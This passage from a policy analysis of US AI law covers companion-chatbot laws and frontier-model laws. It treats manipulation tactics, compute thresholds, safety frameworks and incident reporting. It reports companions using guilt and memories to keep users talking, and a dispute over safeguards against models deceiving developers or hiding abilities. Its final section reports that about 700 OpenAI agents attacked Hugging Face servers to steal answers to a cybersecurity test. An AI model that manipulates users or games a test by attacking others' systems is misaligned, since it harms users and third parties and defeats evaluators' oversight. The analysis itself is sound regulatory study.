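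Connecticut's enacted list is more certain but probably doesn't cover the case. It prohibits techniques intended to extend interaction "by" eight named means, without a word such as "including" that would leave the list open. The attorney general would have to argue that the question about the grandfather was a statement designed to discourage a break, and then explain who designed it. Another clause bars operators from optimising engagement "in any manner that disregards" the other prohibitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that this clause may extend the protections beyond the listed outputs. It might, but the operator can answer that it did not disregard any of the listed prohibitions.

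The earlier Connecticut wording would have required the operator to keep the companion away from minors, whatever it did with their memories. Its list didn't mention memories either, but it did include romantic interaction and encouraging self-harm, and a general model that can hold this conversation can very likely do those things too.

Article 5 doesn't depend on a list of tactics, so a new tactic is no harder to classify. The word "purposefully" leaves room to dispute whose purpose counts when training produced the technique, although the distortion of behaviour need only be an effect. The harm requirement is a larger obstacle to applying the ban. One late night wouldn't qualify, but months of lost sleep, missed school and abandoned friendships might, if the regulator could attribute them to the companion rather than to whatever led the girl to seek it out. Until someone suffers that much,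 or evidence shows that someone is likely to, an operator can reasonably expect that Article 5 won't prohibit this tactic.

### Why a capability test becomes stricter

A capability test depends on what a product could do, and general models can do more each year. A companion limited to two hundred scripted replies can start a romance only if a writer put one in the script, but a general language model can write one in any style, and a user who wants one can lead the model into it. The operator may train the model to refuse and add a filter, but the model is still capable of the behaviour, even if it is less likely.

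Large numbers of users make this worse for the operator. If a listed behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, independently, then the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000. Over a million conversations, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.995%. If the operator makes the companion ten times safer, the chance is still 63%, and if it makes the companion a hundred times safer, the chance is about 10%. A court could interpret "capable" as meaning capable in ordinary use with the safeguards on, which would make the test less strict. Even then, a popular companion would have to be extremely reliable before a single failure stopped being foreseeable.

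Harmful behaviour also becomes easier to foresee as people learn about these systems. After the farewell study, an operator could hardly call emotional pressure on departing users unforeseeable. An operator's own tests have the same effect, since each failure they reveal is evidence that the companion can behave that way. Careful testers would therefore collect more evidence against themselves than careless ones, unless the law gave them some credit for testing.

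So the test can become stricter while products become safer, as newer chatbots generally did in the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues. A company would get credit for this improvement under a performance rule but might not under a capability test.

DLA Piper concluded that the wording might effectively ban providing chatbots to minors in Connecticut, partly because the version it described covered nearly every general-purpose consumer chatbot. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, in 2025, saying its prohibitions might amount to a ban. If some legislators want a ban, an age limit would achieve it more clearly, and operators wouldn't have to work out from a list of harms whether they may serve a 17-year-old.

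### Detecting dependence in conversations

All these laws would be easier to apply if operators and regulators could recognise dependence in a transcript. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, using conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They distinguished *emotional overreliance*, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy, from *relational harm*, the damage that may follow. For example, asking a companion to make every important decision is a sign of overreliance, and losing a friendship as a result is relational harm.

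Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 114 conversations. They found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, and no single behaviour was reliably associated with it. Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open-source language models could find the same behaviours, and the models detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one configuration.

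"At least one configuration" is a generous standard, because an operator has to choose a configuration before knowing which will work. Some behaviours also came from only a few users, and the researchers are unsure whether detection would generalise to others. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, about a quarter of the total, because a character's declaration of love may not express the user's feelings. A regulator can't exclude role-play as easily, because it is a large part of what these products are for. The participants were all adults, while the state clauses protect minors.

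The percentages correspond to 72 conversations with overreliance behaviours and 12 with harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72, a perfect detector of overreliance would flag 60 conversations with no visible harm, five-sixths of its total. Some of those users may come to harm later, but the flags would be weak proof in a case that requires harm, as Article 5 does.

The 14 behaviours are things users do, such as repeatedly seeking support, whereas the laws restrict what the chatbot does. A lonely person may rely heavily on a companion that never manipulated anyone. To prove that a tactic fostered dependence, a regulator would want to compare users whose companions used it with similar users whose companions didn't. Operators routinely run such comparisons when they test new features, so their records may contain the most useful evidence.

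### Vague words, lost warmth and blocked conversations

Reason Foundation considered Washington's bill too vague and wanted concrete product requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that Connecticut doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence". Vagueness is a more serious problem here than in most consumer law because these clauses regulate conversation, and operators unsure of what is banned may suppress speech that the legislature never meant to restrict. Operators might also be able to challenge the clauses under the First Amendment.

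The objection applies more to the general phrases around the listed tactics than to the tactics themselves. De Freitas and colleagues have shown that testers can check for simulated guilt by saying goodbye a few hundred times and counting the replies that use it. A legislature could list the conduct that testers can recognise and add a general clause for the rest, perhaps with lighter penalties under that clause until a regulator has published examples. Washington has roughly this structure, without the lighter penalties. The structure leaves the memory case uncertain, but if there were only a list, operators' certainty would come partly from knowing which tactics remain available.

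Another worry is that these clauses will remove what makes companions helpful. *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the bills as seeking "to regulate loneliness". Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that companions can relieve loneliness because users feel heard. A companion that remembers a grandfather's illness is presumably better at this than one that forgets. Nguyen and colleagues don't treat attachment or affection as harmful in themselves.

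The worry seems overstated for tactics used at a farewell. People who stayed did so because they were annoyed or curious, so a ban would take away little that they enjoyed. The companion could still be affectionate earlier in the conversation and say goodbye warmly. The use of memories is harder to regulate, since the same question may comfort a user at six in the evening and keep her awake at midnight. A rule against opening a new subject after a user says she is leaving would preserve more of the benefit than a ban on remembering. This prescriptive design rule is easy to test, although a model could learn to raise the subject a minute earlier.

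Operators might also over-block, for example by ending any emotional conversation with a teenager or closing their service to minors altogether. False alarms from detection make this a realistic concern, though the damage depends on how the operator responds to them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses, triggered by patterns that recur and combine over time rather than by a single remark. A companion might first stop prompting the user to return and later encourage contact with a friend, with stronger steps reserved for signs of harm. A "reasonable measures" standard allows this approach because it tolerates some failures. Operators have much more reason to exclude teenagers under a capability test, which doesn't tolerate such failures.

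## Which products and users a duty covers

A ban on simulated guilt does not protect a teenager if her chatbot falls outside the statute or its operator counts her as an adult. A duty to assess risks is limited in the same way, because the operator has to assess only the products and users the law covers. A change of model or features can also move a product in or out of a law's scope, even if the law itself is not amended.

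### One assistant under three definitions

Suppose a company offers a general assistant that people use for emails, recipes and homework. At first, the assistant keeps no memory of past sessions and only responds to users' messages. One update lets it remember past sessions, and a later one lets it raise subjects itself. It then asks a user how she has been coping since her divorce.

California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Washington's covers one that gives such responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* calls both definitions capability-based and warns that they may cover tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots. Oregon's definition is narrower because it covers only systems that do all three of the following: retain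 information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

| The assistant | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets each session | Arguable | Probably outside | Outside |
| Remembers past sessions | Probably covered | Probably covered | Outside |
| Also asks unprompted emotional questions | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered if designed to simulate companionship |

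The first row is uncertain in California because the state's definition mentions sustaining a relationship as one way of meeting social needs, so a lawyer could argue that an assistant can also meet them in a single long conversation. Washington makes the ability to sustain a relationship a separate condition, which an assistant that doesn't remember users between conversations would have trouble satisfying.

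Oregon's definition is only partly behaviour-based, although FPF describes it that way, because the system must also be "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship or companionship. The company could say it designed the assistant to be useful and that asking about the divorce was a courtesy. A court might not accept this from a company that had measured how much longer people stayed after such questions.

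In Oregon, a question can count even if it doesn't open a conversation. If a user mentions a headache, asking how long she has had it is a direct response to her input, but then asking whether she has made up with her sister probably isn't. A model could start asking questions like the second one after a round of training, without the company adding any feature that its lawyers would notice.

The capability definitions will cover more products as memory becomes common. That protects people who confide in an assistant that wasn't marketed as a companion, but it also makes "companion chatbot" a less useful category. Oregon's definition keeps the category narrow but is easy for operators to avoid. An app could remember everything a user tells it and talk with them for hours, yet fall outside the law because it never asks an emotional question unprompted. Such an app might be less manipulative,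 but its users could still become suicidal, and Oregon's referral duty wouldn't apply.

### Exemptions that depend on what a product can do

The general assistant would have trouble qualifying for the exemptions for business software. California exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance, so whether the assistant qualifies depends partly on whether its users also discuss personal matters, such as their marriages. Oregon exempts software that "operates solely for" a similar list of purposes. Washington defines a user as someone interacting for personal use, which Gluck thinks may exclude workplace use.

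Washington also denies its customer service exemption to bots that sustain a relationship across interactions and produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. An airline's bot that remembers a regular customer and consoles her about a missed funeral might come under the law. In California, the same bot would remain exempt as long as people used it only for customer service.

The exemption for video games will probably cover fewer games as studios adopt better models. California and Washington exempt a game character only if it is limited to replies about the game and *cannot* discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or unrelated subjects. A scripted innkeeper easily meets this condition, but one built on a general language model can discuss almost anything unless the studio restricts it, and players will try to get around the restrictions. Oregon's condition is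 that the software *does not respond* to such subjects, which looks easier to meet with a filter.

Oregon's treatment of voice devices is harder to defend. California and Washington exempt a stand-alone speaker or voice assistant only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. Oregon exempts these devices without that condition. This made sense for devices that set timers and played songs, but a speaker with a more companionable model could become a widower's main company and still be exempt from Oregon's crisis protocol.

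States also differ in how they treat educational tools. Washington exempts narrowly tailored classroom tools that support specific curriculum goals, as long as they don't offer open-ended companionship. A tutor that only teaches fractions qualifies, but one that also chats about a pupil's weekend may not. Oregon lists education among its exempt purposes and also exempts software that supports patient or resident care in a facility. California has no separate exemption for education.

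### What an operator gains by not knowing a user's age

Many of the stricter duties apply only when the user is a minor, but a user's stated age can conflict with what she says later. For example, a 15-year-old might tick a box to say she is over 18, then complain to her companion chatbot about ninth-grade algebra.

| State | What triggers the duties to minors | Effect of the algebra remark | What the operator gains by not knowing |
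|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operator knows the user is a minor | Probably none unless the operator noticed it | Avoids the duties by not asking or looking |
| Oregon | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | Probably triggers the duties | Gains only by collecting fewer clues |
| Washington | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Probably none if the chatbot is for a general audience | Same as in California, if it avoids appealing to minors |
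| Colorado | Operator must also make a commercially reasonable estimate of age | Should count if the method uses conversations | Little, though it may prefer a weak method |
| Georgia | Similar duty to estimate, limited by the risk of access to sexually explicit features | Depends partly on the product's features | May avoid estimating if the risk is low |

California's rule gives the operator a reason not to analyse conversations for signs of age, although doing so might help it protect children. Oregon's rule removes part of that incentive, because the operator can't safely ignore information it already has. The operator could still let people chat without accounts and delete their conversations quickly, which would be good for privacy but leave less evidence that a user was 15.

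Washington's alternative trigger, that a product is "directed to minors", lets a regulator act without proving what the operator knew about a particular user. A cartoon companion advertised during children's programmes would clearly meet this test, but a general assistant that half the pupils at a school use for homework would be harder to classify. Gluck notes that Washington neither defines the phrase nor authorises an agency to clarify it.

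Colorado and Georgia require operators to try to determine users' ages, but Tobey and colleagues point out that Georgia limits this duty to cases where estimating age is proportionate to the risk from sexually explicit features. That limit is poorly suited to concerns about dependence, because the operator of a companion chatbot with excellent sexual content filters might have only a weak duty to estimate age, even if the chatbot pleads with users not to log off.

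Better models make it harder to decide what an operator knows. A model may infer from the algebra complaint that the user is a teenager and simplify its answers, even though nobody at the company sees the conversation. In Oregon, that inference would be good evidence that the operator had reason to believe she was a minor. Courts in California would have to decide whether the operator *knew*. If they treat a recorded age estimate as knowledge, operators will have a reason not to record one.

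SB 1119 requires California operators to check ages or protect everyone as minors, which removes most of the benefit of not knowing users' ages. Treating everyone as a minor is easy when the duty is only to show a reminder, and FPF thinks Washington's rules may lead some operators to show all users the hourly notice. Restricting romance for everyone is much less attractive, because many adults pay for it. Operators are therefore most likely to want age checks for romance restrictions, even though the checks reduce privacy and make errors.

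### Lobbying over scope

In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, examined chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law. All except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service, which Transformer noted could exempt popular Meta and Google chatbots. Because the exemption depends on where a chatbot is housed, the same model could be covered in its own app and exempt inside a social network.

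The bills also differed on age. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, while Arizona's limited the duties to "an account holder who is a minor". Under Arizona's wording, an operator could avoid duties to children by letting them chat without accounts. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, called such provisions a "technical loophole".

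The trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording for the opposite reason, arguing that the bill could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. Both complaints have some merit, because a stricter knowledge test gives operators a reason to collect more data.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The similar exemptions suggest coordination but don't prove that Google wrote them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google was consistent about what it wanted from legislators.

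All of the six states except Arizona have since enacted companion chatbot laws, though not necessarily with the wording Transformer examined. Hawaii's law is very different from what its March bill suggested. According to Tobey and colleagues, it is the only one of the twelve laws without exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions.

### Training compute as a trigger

The companion chatbot laws apply regardless of a model's size, which is sensible because even a small model can keep a lonely user talking late into the night. Laws on frontier models mainly address catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the risks covered by California's SB 53 as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models are powerful enough to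 be covered.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train such a model. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute.

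Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, cite earlier work which found that compute correlates with capability and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas they can test capability only once a model exists.

Compute's main drawback as a measure is that better algorithms need less of it for the same capability. A concrete example came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan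 as saying that many used "considerably less", and cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

California counts that later training too. Its total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Leaving out a stage that SB 53 counts therefore can't explain Anthropic's figure.

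### Which duties might fall away

Some SB 53 duties apply to the developer as a whole, and others apply to each model separately. According to the National Law Review, frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model below the frontier-model threshold wouldn't need a report, however capable it was.

Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, or started training one intended to cross it. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that some models did cross it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that these include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic would then still have to publish its general safety framework, though that duty concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models and wouldn't necessarily cover the smaller ones.

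A developer that never crossed 10^26 operations would avoid the developer duties as well, even with high revenue, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. The revenue condition narrows the law's coverage and can't bring in developers that the compute threshold misses.

A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but eight times the EU's, so in the EU its provider would face the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact.

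| Model | Operations | Frontier model under SB 53? | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, including reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| The same model after another 3 × 10^25 of training | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Small model trained on a larger model's outputs | 3 × 10^25, or 2.3 × 10^26 with the larger model's training | Probably not | Yes |
| Highly efficient new model | 8 × 10^24 | No | No, but the Commission could designate it |

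In the second row, a modest update triggers the duties because the developer must count the earlier training along with the new. Training a new model from scratch with a more efficient method would reset the count, so the law could cover a weaker, heavily updated model but not a stronger new one.

The third row involves *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. SB 53's counting rule mentions modifications of a preceding model but not the training of a separate teacher. Casper and colleagues consider this a serious loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was partly distilled from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1. They would count the teacher's training, as the Commission proposed in its 2025 draft guidelines, but exempt existing open models because anyone can use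 those for free. A company that distilled an open model could therefore still have a low count.

The EU's lower threshold may only delay the problem. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then fall tenfold, to the EU's threshold of 10^25, in slightly more than two years.

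Whether this makes the thresholds a failure depends on their purpose. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should stop covering older capabilities as they become ordinary. But a model that can help someone cause a disaster doesn't become harmless when better models appear. California's legislature anticipated part of the problem, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text. Kaplan's disclosure points to a more awkward gap for a frontier law, because it concerns a large company's models at the frontier.

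### Alternatives to counting operations

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and development cost, with either one triggering the duties. Data written by people is expensive but takes no training compute to produce, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer that switched from one kind of data to the other to stay below one threshold might therefore cross the other threshold. This makes evasion harder, but algorithmic progress reduces both cost and compute, so it could still bring a model under both thresholds.

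Another possible legal trigger is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as one basis for voluntary limits that laboratories wouldn't cross until they could monitor their models better. It would be a poor legal trigger on its own. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can compensate for a worse pretraining loss, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

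Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and the part AI plays in developing new systems. Legislators could use similar measures to decide which models a duty covers. These measures would track danger more closely than compute does, but a developer might not know its duties until late in development. The developer would also have a reason to test less rigorously, much as a chatbot operator in California has a reason not to ask a user's age.

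California's administration has suggested relying less on thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Such a rule would cover companies that train their models efficiently, but also two-person start-ups, so the state would probably still need a way to decide who has to do the expensive tests. If it based that decision on capability, it could require a cheap initial test from everyone, so that developers couldn't avoid the heavier duties by not testing what their models can do.

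## Reports to the public and to regulators

A law may require the companies it covers to tell outsiders about their products, whether or not they must also change them. The chatbot laws mostly require companies to inform the public, while the frontier laws also require them to send confidential reports to a state office.

| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
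| California, SB 243 | Crisis protocol | The public | Since January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals; procedures for suicidal users | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Yearly from July 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Crisis protocol; number of referrals | The public | By December 31 each year |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Crisis protocol; number of referrals | The public, on the website and inside any app | From January 1, 2027, with no fixed yearly date |
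| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; model report by the time of release |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; internal risks usually every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same publications as SB 53 | The public | From January 1, 2027 |
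| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents; risks from internal use of models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; internal risks usually every three months |

The first draft of Oregon's bill would have sent the counts to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have published a summary, according to an Oregon Legislature analysis. In the amended version described in the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*, operators post the reports on their own websites. This presumably saved the agency some work, but no agency is now responsible for noticing a missing report, and anyone comparing operators has to visit each website. California's office will at least put the figures in one place, although the statute doesn't require it to check them.

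The counts will also arrive late. Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027, and the report due by the end of that year covers 2026, when the referral duty did not yet apply. A referral from January 2027 may not appear in a published count until December 2028, and by then the operator will probably have replaced its model.

SB 1119 keeps California's referral report and adds other disclosures. According to the bill text on GovBuddy, an operator that admits children must publish a child safety policy from July 2027. After each independent audit, the operator must send the attorney general a summary and post a shorter one online. The attorney general's summary must cover how the operator tested whether its safeguards work, which a referral count can't show. But the first audits aren't due until January 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.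 That exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, the kind of product that did worst in the Singapore evaluation.

### Two operators with the same count

Suppose two operators each have 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis at some point in the year. Operator A's system detects 90% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Operator B's system detects 50% and wrongly flags 0.16%. Every user whom the system flags gets one referral. With *N* users, *c* of them in crisis, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the reported number is

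referrals = *c* × *d* + (*N* − *c*) × *f*

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to users in crisis | 1,350 | 750 |
| Referrals to other users | about 998 | about 1,598 |
| Total in the published report | about 2,348 | about 2,348 |
| Users in crisis who got no referral | 150 | 750 |

The published figures are the same, but Operator B misses five times as many people in danger.

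Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. If Operator A installs a better model that wrongly flags only 0.02% of users, its count falls from about 2,348 to 1,550. A parent or journalist might see the drop as neglect, although the system still finds the same 1,350 people. The count could also fall because the model got worse at detection or because fewer users were in crisis.

The totals can also be distorted because the statutes have operators count referrals rather than people. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots repeated their advice after each of ten refusals, while others stopped after the first. If each repetition counts as a referral, the same conversation could add eleven to one operator's total and one to another's.

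### Figures that would make the count useful

Operators could start by reporting how many different people received a referral and how many users they have. Repeat referrals would no longer inflate the count, and large and small operators could be compared. But Operators A and B would still look identical, with about 2.3 people referred per 1,000 users.

The easiest figure to obtain that would distinguish the two operators is the share of referrals that went to people actually in crisis. A clinician who reviewed 200 flagged conversations from each operator would find about 115 genuine cases at A and 64 at B. Multiplying each share by the total count gives roughly 1,350 people in crisis at A and 750 at B. If the two operators have similar users, B is clearly missing more people in crisis.

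If their users differ, the operators also need to estimate how many people they missed, which is much harder. Among users who got no referral, about 1.5 in 10,000 at A and 7.5 in 10,000 at B were in crisis. Finding enough of these users by random sampling would mean reading a great many private conversations. Scripted test conversations would take less work and be less intrusive, especially if every operator used the same set. They would measure detection directly, although companies might train their models on them. If operators reported the results separately for each model version, readers could see whether an update had made detection worse, which a yearly total can hide.

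A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 243 lists two other figures that the state considered, how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The number of detections would have had the same weakness as the number of referrals, but a gap between the two would have revealed users whom the system flagged but did not refer. The second figure would have needed careful interpretation, because a chatbot that asks a despairing user about suicide may be doing the right thing.

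Under the enacted law, which dropped both figures, the annual report "shall include only the information listed". An operator that has measured its detection rate therefore arguably can't include it, but could publish it elsewhere. The restriction appears alongside a ban on personal information, so the legislature may have wanted to protect privacy. A detection rate doesn't identify anyone, so the legislature could allow it without weakening that protection.

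Published protocols could be more useful than the counts because outsiders can test them. If an operator's website says that its chatbot refers suicidal users to crisis services in every language it supports, a researcher can try this in Spanish or Korean, and a false claim may become evidence in a deception case. But California, Oregon and Washington require operators to publish only "details" of a protocol, without saying how much detail is enough. Washington's law comes closest to specifying this by requiring operators to include the safeguards they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. An operator might still try to satisfy that requirement with a paragraph about advanced classifiers and trusted partners, which would give the researcher nothing to test.

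### What earlier disclosure laws achieved

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring companies to inform consumers routinely fail. Such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it in a decision. If 10% of parents open an operator's crisis report, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those choose a different chatbot as a result, the report changes the choice of 1% of parents. People also see so many disclosures that ignoring most of them is sensible. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators like disclosure because it looks helpful and costs the government little, and they worry that it takes the place of better measures.

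This criticism fits the referral count well if the count is meant for parents. The reports from Operators A and B would mislead even a parent who read and understood both. The criticism applies much less to an incident report for a state office, whose staff have a duty to read it.

Most employers published nothing under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

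For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

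The city's enforcement agency did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

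The Comptroller also criticized how the agency took in complaints, kept records and reviewed the audits that employers did post. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. These changes may raise the number of published audits, but they won't establish which employers should have published one.

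Companion chatbots are easier to monitor because anyone can download the app and look for a crisis protocol. It remains uncertain whether the rules cover general assistants whose operators say they aren't companions. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a frontier developer skipped a report because its model fell below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act reduces the problem a little by letting the state know which developers accept that the law covers them. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

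### Safety frameworks that bind their authors

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

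A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can. Because the report comes out with the model, its information is current, an advantage over a referral count that covers a whole year and appears months later.

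New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports under the New York and California laws identical. The wording differs slightly, though. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. That difference could matter if a regulator challenges a framework as vague.

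Neither law sets a level of safety that the plan must achieve. A California Assembly analysis says SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. It only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company's duty therefore depends heavily on what it chose to promise.

The first public dispute over such a promise began about a month after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against dangers such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

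OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model, and neither had its testing. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

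Outsiders could make this allegation only because OpenAI had published its framework, and the law gave them a reason to expect an answer. That is a benefit of publication, but OpenAI also wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. A developer that wants to avoid such disputes can write a vaguer framework next time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project says it has found a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this issue, so its findings are best read as allegations, but anyone can check them against the published documents.

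In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, a Frontier Governance Framework that maps its safety practices to SB 53 and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Critics complained that the underlying safety framework had dropped manipulation from its list of risks (Marchetti, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to restore it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale death, injury and property damage from a few kinds of incident. These reports will therefore probably contain little about whether a chatbot fosters emotional dependence.

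### An attack below the reporting threshold

SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* narrowly. Two of its four categories cover a breach of a model's security and a loss of control over a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. The third covers harm on the catastrophic scale that SB 53 mainly addresses. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. This deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

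In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, some 700 agents took part, and they were essentially trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

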